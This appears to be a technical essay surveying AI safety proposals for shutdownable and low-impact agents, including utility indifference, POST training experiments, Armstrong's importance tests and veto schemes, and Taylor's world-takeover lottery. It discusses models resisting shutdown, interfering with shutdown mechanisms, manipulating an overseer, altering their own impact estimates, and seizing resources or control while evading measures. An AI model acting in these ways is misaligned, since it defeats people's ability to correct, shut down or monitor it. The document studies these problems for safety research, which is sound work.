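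The fixed correction does show the extra taking as a loss of 60, because M(v) scores 40 instead of 100. But it offsets the first 30 units taken, and it makes an S(u) that takes nothing appear 30 points better than no S(u) at all. It also adds a direct arrow from X to v, so switching from ¬X to X raises the score by 30 even if the number of paperclips stays the same. X therefore has value in itself under the corrected goal, which violates assumption A.6.

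Compensation does not end the conflict either. Once S(u) is running, M(v) has the bonus whatever it does next, and every extra paperclip still adds a point. With the fixed correction, for example, M(v) can raise its score from 100 to 130 by taking back the 30 units. Similarly, the AI with the detonator still preferred some worlds with an explosion to others.

V therefore needs a condition weaker than full indifference. The no-direct-arrow rule is suitable because it still lets v fall when S(u) uses up material.

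A fixed correction could still remove the effect of S(u) merely being switched on. The engineers who liked S(u) had a happiness of 60 with it off and 65 with it on, even when it did nothing. The designer could measure this gap using a dummy S(u) with its output cable cut, then subtract 5 points whenever X holds, without ever recalculating. If the real S(u) drained a river and the engineers' happiness fell to 40, the corrected score would be 35, compared with 60 under ¬X. The loss of 25 reflects only what S(u) did. But the rule against direct arrows would need an exception for this subtraction. The method also doesn't help with the staples-or-paperclips goal if M(v) learns about X in time, because there is then no gap to subtract.

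### Having no preference about when shutdown comes

Utility indifference relies on a shorter and a longer life having exactly equal utility for an agent, so the smallest improvement to the longer one gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have no preference between shorter and longer lives, even when one is improved.

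He defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it would always choose the first, and lacks a preference between them if it would choose at random. Somebody might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint. Giving each flavour a number can't represent this pattern, because pistachio's number would have to equal those of both kinds of mint, and mint with chips needs a higher number than plain mint. Economists call such preferences incomplete.

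A trajectory is one possible history of the agent, from its start until shutdown. Under Thornley's condition, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), the agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of equal length, but none between trajectories of different lengths.

Thornley argues that real choices involve probabilities, so POST doesn't imply that the agent would choose at random whether to resist shutdown. Resisting makes an early shutdown less likely and allowing it makes a later one less likely, but both remain possible either way. The two options therefore include the same possible lengths with different probabilities. From POST and some further conditions that he expects competent agents to satisfy, Thornley derives Neutrality, which says roughly that the agent never gives up something it values to shift probability from one length to another.

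In his example, a misaligned agent wants only paperclips. It loses one paperclip if it resists shutdown, but its chance of running longer rises from 10 to 90 per cent.

| Option | Paperclips in a short life | Paperclips in a long life | Chance of a long life | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser resists, because 1.8 is more than 1.2. A neutral agent compares the options at each length, and it allows shutdown because doing so gives one more paperclip in both cases. The argument works only if, for every way of resisting, there is a way of allowing shutdown that is at least as good at every length and better at one or more.

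Neutrality gives no answer if one option is better in a short life and the other in a long life. For such choices, Thornley derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+. If options A and B include the same finite set of possible lengths, the agent chooses A whenever

Σ u(A | l) > Σ u(B | l)

where the sum runs over the lengths l, and u(A | l) is the expected utility of A given that length. The probabilities of the lengths don't appear. The agent behaves roughly like somebody who tries to do well in life but is certain that nothing can affect the chance of dying at any moment. In the example, allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4 and resisting scores 0 + 2 = 2.

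Critics of incomplete preferences point out that an agent with such preferences may make a series of trades in which it pays for something it could have had for free. An agent that noticed this might complete its preferences to protect itself. Thornley answers that it can instead make a plan and stick to it. Some philosophers consider that irrational, but he thinks this matters little if designers can train agents to do it.

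### A neutral agent still wants the material

Thornley's paperclip agent allows shutdown, but POST does not make it share its material. Suppose M(v) satisfies Neutrality+, can make at most 50 paperclips in each of two periods, and may face shutdown after either one. If it leaves S(u) alone, it has 70 units and makes 50 paperclips in a short life and 70 in a long one, a sum of 120. If it instead uses 10 units and part of the first period to remove S(u), it gains another 30 units for the second period and makes 40 paperclips in a short life and 90 in a long one, a sum of 130. The second sum is higher, so M(v) removes S(u) regardless of its attitude to its own shutdown.

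Competition for resources could also weaken the guarantee about shutdown. If M(v) seized a power station because more electricity meant more paperclips at every length, it might also make itself harder to switch off. Resisting shutdown would then have a benefit and no drawback for M(v). Thornley's result would still apply if M(v) could get the same electricity while leaving the off switch intact, but that may not be possible.

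Thornley mentions that similar conditions might suit other cases in which an agent should have preferences within a situation but not between situations. For A.6, such a condition would give M(v) preferences only between histories that agree about X. But it would allow the staples-or-paperclips goal, under which more staples are better when X holds and more paperclips are better when it doesn't. The designer also couldn't count the loss of 30 paperclips, because M(v) would have no preference between 70 paperclips with X and 100 without it.

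### Training experiments and shutdown tests

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained agents to satisfy POST in small grid worlds. An agent moves between cells and collects coins before a time limit, and one cell holds a button that delays shutdown. It plays the same grid many times without remembering how long its earlier runs lasted. The reward for a coin is

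λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here c is the coin's value and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of the chosen length, so longer runs don't earn a higher reward just because they offer more coins. The number of available lengths is k, the current run is number i, and a counts the earlier runs of the same length. With two lengths and λ = 0.9, repeating the first run's length in the second run multiplies the reward by about 0.95, while switching multiplies it by about 1.05. The agent can't remember which length it chose before, so its best policy is to choose at random and then collect as much as it can.

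Cullen and colleagues trained the agents with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 grids not used in training. They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written versions of the task and tested it on 1,000 new prompts. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that an agent collects, given the length of its run. Neutrality is 0 if the agent always picks the same length and 1 if it picks each of two lengths equally often.

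| System | Usefulness, ordinary training | Usefulness, POST training | Neutrality, ordinary training | Neutrality, POST training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.667 | 0.742 | 0 | 0.747 |
| A2C | 0.635 | 0.742 | 0 | 0.769 |
| Language model | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.966 |

In the grid worlds, ordinarily trained agents did better on the training grids but worse on the new ones. Cullen and colleagues suspect that random choice helped the POST agents by keeping them from fitting the training grids too closely. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that Cullen and colleagues measure performance relative to the length of the run. An agent can therefore get a perfect usefulness score while passing up a longer run with more valuable coins.

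A further test came closer to shutdown resistance. In 100 prompts, the language model could influence a human overseer, which gave a higher expected reward but weakened oversight. The alternative left oversight intact and gave a higher reward for each run length. The model chose to influence the overseer 91 per cent of the time after ordinary training and 47 per cent after POST training. The reduction is large, but an agent with Neutrality+ would never have influenced the overseer. We'd expect a rate close to one half if the model had learned to choose at random but had not learned to avoid giving up reward for a longer run. Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested whether POST training produces Neutrality+.

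Larger models already resist shutdown in some artificial tests. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave leading models tools and a task to finish in an environment with an explicit shutdown mechanism. Some of the models interfered with the mechanism while trying to complete the task. The paper also tests a small model by making it choose between "keep" and "stop" in invented shutdown scenarios, but warns that choosing "keep" doesn't show that a model has a goal or motive of self-preservation.

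The argument about resources doesn't require such a motive either, since an unfinished task is reason enough to stay on. But these results set a harder standard for POST than the coin grids do. A model has to remain neutral when shutdown would leave real work undone and resisting would take almost no effort. In theory, a neutral agent allows shutdown if resisting would use any effort or resources at all, but a model that has learned neutrality only approximately may not be deterred by a very small amount.

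## Using the class of goals to measure the AI's influence

Compensating M(v) for the material that S(u) takes hides the loss. Armstrong's test leaves the loss uncompensated and uses it to measure S(u)'s influence, because an S(u) with little influence should make little difference to any goal in V. To turn this into a rule designers could apply, he needed a number for how much a fact matters and something to compare it with.

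### Two conditions on importance

Armstrong began by supposing that a universal measure of importance exists, and called it I. Let e be the evidence about the world from before either agent starts. Then I(X | Y(v) ∧ e) is the importance of X when M(v) exists (∧ means "and"), and I(Y(v) | X ∧ e) is the importance of turning on M(v) when S(u) exists. An S(u) with low impact should meet two conditions:

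I(Y(v) | X ∧ e) ≫ I(X | Y(v) ∧ e)

|I(X | Y(v) ∧ e) − I(X | ¬Y(v) ∧ e)| ≈ 0

The first condition is that S(u) matters far less than an unrestrained maximiser would. The second is that X matters about as much whether or not M(v) exists. An S(u) that hides only when M(v) is there to look for it would fail the second condition.

Armstrong thought it moderately unlikely that such an I exists, since it would have to rank an earthquake against an election without reference to any goal. His substitute is an idealised predictor, AM, which has immense computing power and exists only in the calculation. Given a goal v and a rival maximiser with a goal v′, which may be different, the importance of X is

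AM_v(X | Y(v′) ∧ e) = |E(v | X ∧ Y(v′) ∧ e) − E(v | ¬X ∧ Y(v′) ∧ e)|

where AM works out both expectations. This is the gap that failed as an entry rule for V because it excluded every goal that S(u) harms. In a measurement, a gap for such goals is exactly what the designer is looking for.

Suppose the world holds 100 units of material and people turn 10 of them into paperclips. If M(v) exists, it makes a paperclip from every unit that S(u) leaves. The table shows the importance scores for three versions of S(u), where v and v′ are both the paperclip goal.

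| | S(u) takes 30 units | S(u) takes 1 unit | S(u) takes 95 units, but none if M(v) exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of M(v), given X | 60 | 89 | 95 |
| Importance of X, given M(v) | 30 | 1 | 0 |
| Importance of X, without M(v) | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The first version fails both conditions, although without M(v) it would look harmless, because the 30 units would have gone unused. The second version passes if the designer accepts a difference of 1 as close enough to zero. The version that hides takes nearly all the material, but it passes the first condition easily and fails the second by only 5 points because people were using so little of the material.

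The rival's goal matters because the rival's actions can hide the effects of S(u). If M(v′) drains every river to cool its factories, S(u) can drain them too without making any difference to a goal about clean rivers. If the rival needed no water, the damage would be visible. Armstrong therefore proposed taking the largest gap over every pair of goals v′ and v in V. With 1,000 goals this means a million pairs, and he wanted V to be far larger.

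Armstrong and Levinstein leave out the rival and vary the background facts instead:

R = max |E(u′ | F, X) − E(u′ | F, ¬X)|

The maximum covers every goal u′ in the class and every set of facts F compatible with both X and ¬X. Suppose S(u) pumps water from a river. In a wet year this prevents a flood and saves 20 tonnes of grain, and in a dry year it ruins 20 tonnes. If the two kinds of year are equally likely, the gap is zero, but adding to F the fact that the year is dry raises the gap to 20 tonnes.

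The facts can also create a gap where Armstrong and Levinstein don't want one. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who eats apricots instead of biscuits and, partly for that reason, swings a very close election from Bob to Alice. They don't want this to count as high impact, since many small events could have had the same effect. If nobody could have predicted the result, the two expectations are nearly equal. But if the facts included the voter's response to apricots, the result would be predictable, so the designer has to restrict the facts as well as the goals.

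### What it is worth to know X

Armstrong introduced the test by asking whether it would be valuable to know that S(u) is on. Armstrong and Levinstein also describe their measure as informational value, but their formulas measure how much better or worse a goal fares if X happens. *Defining a limited satisficer* lists the two as separate requirements, and they can give opposite results.

In decision theory, the value of knowing a fact is an agent's expected score if it learns the fact before choosing a plan, minus its best expected score without learning it. Suppose M(v) has the paperclip goal and cannot stop an S(u) that uses 30 units. The gap is 30, but M(v) turns all the available material into paperclips in either case, so knowing X has no value to it.

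Under the staples-or-paperclips goal, when S(u) uses no resources, the gap is 0 if M(v) learns about X in time. If M(v) doesn't, and the odds on X are even, its expected utility is 50 whatever mixture of staples and paperclips it makes, so knowing X is worth 100 − 50 = 50.

In the first of the two remaining cases, S(u) uses no ore but moves all of it from a northern mine to a southern one, and M(v), which makes paperclips, has time to dig at only one of the mines. In the second, v counts paperclips and adds a bonus of 50 points if X happens.

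| Case | Gap, if M(v) learns about X in time | Value of knowing X at even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips; S(u) uses 30 units | 30 | 0 |
| Paperclips; S(u) moves the ore | 0 | 50 |
| Staples if X, paperclips if ¬X; S(u) does nothing | 0 | 50 |
| Paperclips, plus 50 points if X; S(u) does nothing | 50 | 0 |

In the first two rows, S(u) has changed the world, and each measure misses one of the changes. In the last two, S(u) has done nothing, and each measure gives one false alarm. A designer who uses the gap has to exclude goals with a bonus for X from V, but could allow the staples-or-paperclips goal as long as M(v) learns about X in time. A designer who uses the value of knowing has to exclude the staples-or-paperclips goal, but could allow goals with a bonus for X. The rule against direct arrows from X to v excludes both kinds of goal, so the same V would work for either measure.

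Knowing whether X is true becomes more valuable if M(v) can fight back. Suppose M(v) can spend 10 units to remove the S(u) that uses 30. If it knows whether X is true, it scores 90 under X and 100 under ¬X, an average of 95. Without knowing, its best plan is to spend the 10 units either way, for a score of 90, so the knowledge is worth 5.

The value of knowing X also depends on how likely X is. Armstrong set the probability of X close to 1. At 0.999, an M(v) with the staples-or-paperclips goal could make staples for an expected utility of 99.9, so knowing X would add only 0.1. Almost any S(u) would look unimportant at those odds. The gap avoids this problem because each expectation is conditional on X or ¬X. A designer who preferred the value of knowing would have to calculate it as if X and ¬X were equally likely.

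### Facts worth learning and facts worth changing

Armstrong's earlier variant, in *Detecting agents and subagents*, uses both ideas. A resource-gathering agent, which collects resources before it has a use for them, receives all the details of one slice of space-time. In the first version, it can pass only a few of these details to an active copy of itself, and the designer looks at which ones it chooses. In the second, it can flip some of the facts, and the designer looks at which ones it chooses to flip.

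The message shows what is valuable to know, and the flipped facts show where the gaps are. Armstrong expected the message to mention any powerful AI, which seems right if the copy can do something about the AI. If the copy can't, the gatherer would still flip the fact that S(u) exists, but it would use its message for facts the copy can use.

He hoped to find subagents in the same way. Suppose S(u) has built a powerful helper. Learning about both S(u) and the helper is worth less than the sum of the values of learning about each alone, because each is evidence of the other. Changing the goal of S(u) would be worth a great deal if S(u) still controls the helper, but would achieve little if it has lost control. The designer could also track importance over time and look for a sudden jump from one place to another. If S(u) spread its work over many helpers to avoid such a jump, importance would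 be concentrated in one place and then disperse, which would also be a sign of subagents.

This method doesn't depend on how the helper works internally. Kenton and colleagues would not consider a helper an agent if it were as inflexible as a thermostat, but the resource gatherer would still want to know about it if it controlled enough material.

### Combining the goals in V

The test produces a gap for each goal, and the designer has to combine them. Armstrong gave no formula for his softmax (a smoothed maximum) or his soft minimum, but one standard formula covers both, along with the maximum and the average. For gaps d₁ to dₙ,

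D = (1/k) × ln[(e^(k·d₁) + … + e^(k·dₙ)) / n]

D is close to the largest gap when k is large and positive, the average gap when k is close to zero, and the smallest gap when k is large and negative. Suppose S(u) drains a river, which lowers the score on the one goal about the river by 30 points and on every other goal by 1 point.

| Method | 10 goals | 1,000 goals |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 30 | 30 |
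| Softmax (k = 0.1) | 11.0 | 1.2 |
| Average | 3.9 | 1.03 |
| Soft minimum (k = −0.1) | 2.0 | 1.0 |

With an average or a mild softmax, broadening V makes the test less safe here, contrary to its purpose, because the added goals dilute the one that reflects the damage to the river. Only the maximum keeps that damage at full weight. But a single disguised goal can dominate the maximum, so the broader V is, the more the test depends on keeping such goals out.

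*Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) addresses a similar choice. Its agent finishes its task and leaves the world to others, whose interests it knows only as a probability distribution over value functions. One version of the agent's reward includes the average value the others can expect, which encourages the agent to help them as well as avoid harming them. Another uses the lowest value instead of the average, to guard against rare disasters. A third gives no credit for raising a value above its starting level, so the agent gains nothing by helping.

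Armstrong's soft minimum applies to the size of each effect, while theirs applies to final scores and so emphasises whoever ends up worst off. Armstrong's importance formula uses absolute values, so an S(u) that gave M(v) 30 extra paperclips would count as just as influential as one that took 30 away. This suits a test of influence, but it also penalises an AI for being useful.

### Goals with no common unit

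An M(v) that scores 1,000 points per paperclip behaves the same as one that scores one point per paperclip, because the two goals rank all plans and gambles the same way. But the gap rises from 30 to 30,000. Whoever writes down the goals can therefore decide which one dominates a maximum or an average by choosing the units.

This problem arises in *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019), whose penalty covers many goals at once. Before each action, the agent compares how well it could pursue each auxiliary goal after the action with how well it could after doing nothing. The penalty is the sum of the absolute changes divided by the total the agent could achieve across the goals after doing nothing. If all the goals use the same unit, the unit cancels out, but one goal can still dominate the penalty. Suppose two goals are each worth 100 after doing nothing, and an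 action lowers the first by 50 and leaves the second unchanged. The penalty is 50/200 = 0.25. Multiplying the first goal by 1,000 raises the penalty to about 0.5, while multiplying the second instead lowers it to about 0.0005.

In their experiments, Turner and colleagues avoided this by drawing all the rewards at random between 0 and 1. They normally used 30 auxiliary goals, but five were enough to stop the agent from causing side effects in small grid worlds. They concluded that the ability to pursue one goal tends to rise and fall with the ability to pursue others. Where that is true, the method of combining goals matters less, because the same damage affects most of the goals.

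The philosophical problem of choosing between moral theories has the same structure. A person who is unsure which of two theories is right can't simply add their numbers, because the theory with the bigger numbers would win. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, which presents joint work with Owen Cotton-Barratt, Toby Ord and Will MacAskill, compares several ways to rescale such numbers. The simplest, min-max, sets the difference between the best and worst expected scores that the agent could bring about to 1. Applied to V, it gives these results:

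| Goal | Raw gap | Best minus worst score for M(v) without S(u) | Scaled gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips, 1 point each | 30 | 100 | 0.3 |
| Paperclips, 1,000 points each | 30,000 | 100,000 | 0.3 |
| One point if the river is clean; S(u) drains it | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The designer has to calculate the range in the world without S(u). If the designer recalculated it with S(u) present, M(v) would reach the top of its range in both worlds and the gap would disappear, as it did when the designer recalculated the compensation.

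Min-max depends heavily on the worst outcome. Suppose the paperclip goal also gives −1,000,000 points to a war that M(v) could start but never would. The range becomes 1,000,100, so the loss of 30 paperclips counts as only 0.00003.

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* instead defends rescaling by variance, because it most plausibly gives every theory or person an "equal say". Variance depends on how the scores are spread over all the available plans, so it changes if the designer lists one plan several times. If M(v) has one plan that scores 0 and one that scores 100, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 50, and a loss of 30 becomes 0.6. If the list contains 99 trivially different copies of the better plan, the standard deviation is about 10 and the same loss becomes about 3. Min-max gives 0.3 for both lists. An equal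 say is also a principle for reaching a compromise between goals, while Armstrong's test has to detect damage even when it shows up in only one goal's score.

A reader of the first of these works proposed making one dollar equally valuable under every theory. For V, the natural counterpart is a unit of material. The loss caused by S(u) would then be the amount of material M(v) would need to make up for it, which is 30 units for the paperclip goal. This is easy to interpret, but an extra unit adds no value under a goal that stops at 50 paperclips, so the designer would have to divide by zero. The reader also recognized that theories under which money has no value might give pathological results, and suggested using a broad basket of resources.

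*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) avoids the problem by using goals that a person either attains or doesn't. Each goal's score is a discounted probability between 0 and 1, so no goal can dominate because of the units it is measured in. A person's power is the base-2 logarithm of the sum of these scores after each is raised to an exponent greater than 1. In the paperclip example, the single goal becomes 100 goals, from "at least 1 paperclip" to "at least 100". Ignoring delays, M(v) can attain all 100 goals when S(u) is absent but only 70 when it is present, so M(v)'s power falls from log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 to log₂ 70 ≈ 6.1.

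Across people, Heitzig and Potham use a kind of soft minimum, which they derive from axioms such as aversion to inequality:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ·I)

Here I is each person's power, and ξ sets how much weight the weakest people get. With ξ = 1, two people who each have a power of 4 give P = 3, while two people with powers of 7 and 1 give a P of about 1. The aim is to have an AI protect human power, so the formula gives the weakest people the most weight. This shows that a designer can derive a formula from stated principles, but it doesn't settle how to combine the goals of imaginary maximisers, which have no claim to fair treatment.

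### What to compare S(u) with

Even with a common scale, the condition must specify how much larger counts as "far larger", and Armstrong admitted that the symbol ≫ is ill-defined. M(v) could eventually fill all the space within its reach. An S(u) that took over only the Earth might be a billion times less important than that, so the condition could permit a catastrophe.

He suggested two smaller benchmarks. A weak maximiser, WM(v), pursues v to some extent, but people can easily thwart it. Comparing S(u) with WM(v) is a stricter test because it sets an upper limit that people can handle. The designer could also compare X with the death of a particular person or, better, with the death or the birth and upbringing of a person in general. An S(u) that passed would have about as much influence as one human being.

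Measuring the AI's importance against a person's gives odd results for some goals. One death hardly affects the number of paperclips in the universe, so under the paperclip goal S(u) could use very little metal. Under a goal that counts human lives, an S(u) that caused one death would be exactly as important as a person and would pass. Some people also matter far more than others. And a designer who approves a million AIs on this basis may end up with the influence of a million people, perhaps all acting in the same direction. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that many low-impact AIs could have a large effect together. They suggest making each AI indifferent to the others, but call this a patch.

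The designer could replace the comparison with a penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein give the AI the goal

U = u − μR

where R is the measured impact and μ sets how much impact matters. They want u to have an upper bound that is fairly easy to approach, so that the AI can't justify a huge impact by a huge gain in u. The difficulty then moves to μ. The designer could start with a value so high that the AI does nothing, and lower it until the AI does something useful. But a million steps might change nothing, and the next might take the AI straight from inactivity to dangerous behaviour. There may be no safe setting at all, because news that the AI had done anything could affect economic policy or later AI research. Armstrong (2015), in *Creating a satisficer*, took another route and let a hypothetical opponent veto the design.

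### An S(u) that fights back

S(u) can't pass the test by planning to destroy M(v) immediately. If it did, switching on M(v) would change almost nothing, so the importance of M(v) given X would be close to zero. Since S(u) must be far less important than M(v), the limit on its importance would be close to zero too.

Partial resistance causes more trouble. Suppose the designers describe an M(v) that starts in the building next to S(u), where S(u) could easily sabotage it. X would then be very important if M(v) exists, perhaps 1,000 on some scale. The second condition requires X to be about equally important if M(v) doesn't exist, so a dangerous S(u) that scores 990 in that world satisfies it, while a much safer one that scores 5 does not. If M(v) has an importance of a million, the dangerous S(u) also satisfies the first condition.

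Armstrong's remedy was to define Y(v) as the existence of some v-maximiser, without saying which or where. An object might count as a v-maximiser if calling it one is a good model of what it does. The designer would also have to give M(v) some resources to start with. Armstrong thought defining resources in general would be very hard, but listing some useful ones, within limits of time and space, would be considerably easier.

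The design of S(u) can reduce the problem too. In *Defining a limited satisficer*, Armstrong wanted S(u) to put up no effective resistance, even to M(−u), a minimiser of its own goal. A reader objected that an ordinary satisficer would use everything it had to stop M(−u) once its threshold was in danger, and Armstrong replied that this was the behaviour he wanted to avoid. Another reader suggested telling S(u) about agents with other goals and having it avoid threats, retaliation and trade with them, so that those agents could act as if S(u) didn't exist.

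### Agents that have to predict one another

To apply the test to itself, S(u) has to estimate what AM would estimate about a world that contains both S(u) and M(v). Armstrong assumed that the agents can predict one another, perhaps using work by Paul Christiano and Benja Fallenstein on self-referential probabilities.

There may be more than one consistent prediction. Suppose S(u) needs 1 unit for its task, and M(v) could remove it using 5. If S(u) expects to be left alone, it uses 1 unit, removal isn't worthwhile, and X has an importance of 1. If S(u) expects an attack, it uses another 29 units for defences, and removing it then takes 20. M(v) now gains by attacking, since it uses 20 units to recover 30, and X has an importance of 20. Each expectation is correct, so accurate prediction alone doesn't determine the score.

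If the designer can't define AM, M(v) could estimate the AI's influence instead. Armstrong imagines M(v) in a box before either S(u) or its rival exists, with the power to prevent X by accepting a fixed penalty. An M(v) that expects to lose 30 paperclips to S(u) will accept a penalty of 29 but not one of 31, so its choices reveal how much X matters to it. To give S(u) a reason to work out those choices, the designer would also put a version of S(u) in a box and let it override M(v) by accepting a penalty. In this form, the method detects only harm, because an M(v) that expected S(u) to be useful would never accept a penalty to prevent X, however large the benefit. To measure benefit, the designer would also have to let M(v) accept a penalty to bring X about.

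The importance score also depends on the AI's own predictions, which the AI may be able to change. Armstrong and Levinstein note that the AI calculates the penalty R with its own probability estimates. If the code defines those estimates as the output of a certain box, the AI can lower its measured impact by altering the box. They want an abstract definition of the estimates instead, but point out that part of the estimating may happen elsewhere, for example in the software that prepares the data. They are not fully reassured by the argument that an AI committed to low impact should want its later versions to have low impact too.

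## Letting a hypothetical opponent veto the AI's design

To use the importance test, a designer has to decide how much influence is too much. Six months before he proposed that test, Armstrong sketched a scheme in which two hypothetical agents settle the question. One designs the AI and wants it to hinder a goal v, while the other wants to advance v and can veto the design. He hoped that the designs that weren't vetoed would neither advance nor hinder v much.

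### What other agents should think of S(u)

The scheme is an attempt to build the AI that *Defining a limited satisficer* describes. According to that post, many maximisers M(v), real or hypothetical, should find that:

- they would gain little by converting S(u) into S(v), as they would if it controlled a lot of material;
- they would gain little by trading with it, for example by helping with u in return for help with v;
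- knowing whether it exists hardly helps them predict the future;
- its existence hardly changes the expected value of v.

S(u) should also give no effective help to M(u), which maximises u, and no effective resistance to M(−u), which minimises it. Armstrong described this as being "poor allies and weak enemies". An S(u) that helped M(u) could escape its own limits by building M(u) and working for it. An S(u) that fought M(−u) as hard as it could would change the world a great deal whenever its goal was threatened. Lastly, S(u) should not make large changes for small gains in u, if that can be measured.

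Readers of the post pointed out that an ordinary satisficer doesn't fit this description. It would probably help M(u) up to some point and would certainly resist M(−u) after some point, but the post specifies neither point. Armstrong answered that people consider what they can achieve and how hard it would be before they choose a threshold, and that he wanted to automate that judgement too. But the list still only describes how a finished AI would behave.

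### The designer and the verifier

The designer, M(u − v), acts to make u high and v low. It can affect the world only by writing a blank design, S(), into which people later insert u. While writing the design, it doesn't know what u and v are, except that u has an upper limit that is easy to approach.

The verifier is M(εu + v), where ε is a small number that the designer doesn't know. The verifier does know both goals, and it cares mostly about v and slightly about u. It reads the design and the designer's whole chain of reasoning, then decides only whether to allow S(u). Nobody intends to run the verifier, but it decides as if somebody will later release it into the world.

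S(u) changes the expected value of u by Δu and the expected value of v by Δv. The designer gains Δu − Δv, and the verifier gains εΔu + Δv. The verifier vetoes the design if its gain is negative.

For example, let u be 1,000 points if a staple reaches an engineer's desk by Friday and 0 otherwise. With ε = 0.01, the staple is worth 10 points to the verifier. The goal v counts paperclips, and the verifier expects to be free on Saturday and to turn 100 units of material into 100 paperclips.

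| What S(u) does | Δu | Δv | Designer's gain | Verifier's gain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the staple from 1 unit | 1,000 | −1 | 1,001 | 9 | Allow |
| Makes the staple and scraps 8 more units | 1,000 | −9 | 1,009 | 1 | Allow |
| Makes the staple and spends 29 more units on guards and spares | 1,000 | −30 | 1,030 | −20 | Veto |
| Makes the staple and leaves M(εu + v) tools worth 20 paperclips | 1,000 | 20 | 980 | 30 | Allow |

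The designer won't submit the last design, because it helps v. It would most like to submit the third, but a veto would leave it with nothing. If it knew v and ε, it would choose something like the second design and do as much damage as the verifier tolerates. But this is unattractive when it is uncertain about ε, because scrapping the 8 units gains only 8 points, while each extra percentage point of veto risk loses about 10.

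The designer's ignorance of v prevents a worse way around the veto. A designer that knew v was about paperclips could write an S() that took over the planet but set aside enough metal to keep the number of paperclips the same. If v and −v are equally likely, a design that moves v by more than 10 points in either direction is vetoed half the time. One reader found it strange to rely so heavily on ignorance. Somebody still has to choose the designer's probabilities for the various goals well, because they determine which kinds of damage S() avoids.

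### What the scheme assumes

| Assumption | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| u has an upper limit that is easy to approach | If every staple were worth 1,000 points, the verifier would get 10 points per staple and 1 per paperclip, so it would let S(u) turn everything into staples |
| The designer doesn't know u | S() would suit one goal, and Armstrong wanted a general design |
| The designer doesn't know v or ε | It could do harm up to the verifier's limit, or protect v and damage everything else |
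| The designer acts only through S() | It could lower v by other means |
| The verifier expects to be free later, with power to pursue v | It would have no use for the material that S(u) takes |
| Resources are finite | S(u) could use any amount without lowering v |
| The verifier can only accept or reject | It could bargain for an S(u) that serves v |

Armstrong noted that a designer can cap any utility function at an arbitrary number, but the cap may still be hard to reach. A reader of *New(ish) AI control ideas* contrasted two capped goals. An AI that wants 100 paperclips and has a factory will probably make them in an unsurprising way. An AI that wants no more than 100 cases of malaria to exist might turn all matter into space probes to look for more cases. Asking for 100 fewer cases than if the AI had stayed off could also set an extreme target, because people might have built a malaria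 minimiser instead. The verifier would presumably veto the probes, but then S(u) might do nothing useful.

The Friday deadline in the example also matters. Without it, the verifier could make the staple itself after its release, so it would reject any S(u) that used more material than it would use for the same job.

The scheme also does not work for every v. If v is −u, the verifier maximises εu − u, a negative multiple of u, so it vetoes any S(u) that would increase u. Including −u among the goals therefore does not make S(u) a weak enemy of M(−u). Other goals may help indirectly, because a verifier that expects to compete with S(u) for material has a reason to veto designs that would fight back.

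### Two opposed verifiers or one resource gatherer

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor suggested a simpler arrangement in comments on Armstrong's post. The designer would know u and maximise it. A veto would go to either M(εu + v) or M(εu − v), chosen at random, or to both. She thought a large penalty for a veto might also make the easy upper limit unnecessary. The penalty would make the designer more careful, but it wouldn't help in the case of unlimited staples, where the verifier itself wants S(u) to make more of them.

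Armstrong thought that giving both verifiers a veto was similar to giving a veto to a resource-gathering agent that expects to learn later whether its goal is v or −v. Taylor objected that such an agent would be indifferent to S(u) unless it expected to exist in the future. Armstrong replied that it does expect to exist, at least hypothetically, and therefore wants resources.

Taylor accepted this but pointed to a remaining difference. If S(u) raises v by one point and does nothing else to it, M(εu − v) objects, provided that its gain from u is smaller than one point. The resource gatherer doesn't care, because the gain under v cancels the loss under −v. The staple example, with many paperclips already in the world, shows the same pattern on a larger scale:

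| Effect of S(u), besides making the staple | M(εu + v) | M(εu − v) | Resource gatherer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 20 paperclips from material that nobody else can use | Gains 30, allows | Loses 10, vetoes | Gains 0, indifferent |
| Takes 30 units of usable material | Loses 20, vetoes | Loses 20, vetoes | Loses 30, vetoes |

Two opposed verifiers are therefore stricter than the gatherer. They limit how far v can move in either direction, while the gatherer limits only the loss of its options. The gatherer would let S(u) repaint every building on Earth if repainting them again took few enough resources. But the stricter rule could easily block everything, because with a broad V almost any useful act moves some goal by more than its verifier allows.

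### Taylor's lottery

Taylor also doubted that keeping every E(v) fixed would protect people, particularly if no v resembled human values. Armstrong replied that an AI can't destroy human values on a large scale without killing or neutralising people. An M(v) would then face less human opposition and have much better prospects, so the AI would count as having a large impact. Taylor then described a design that takes over the world without changing the expectations.

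The designer first works out the default expected value of each v, perhaps from its beliefs about which goal a future singleton (a single agent in control of the world) will have. It then writes an S(u) that picks an agent at random and lets that agent take over. For almost every v that the designer considers possible, the candidates include one agent that maximises εu + v and another that maximises εu − v. The designer sets the odds so that almost every E(v) equals its default.

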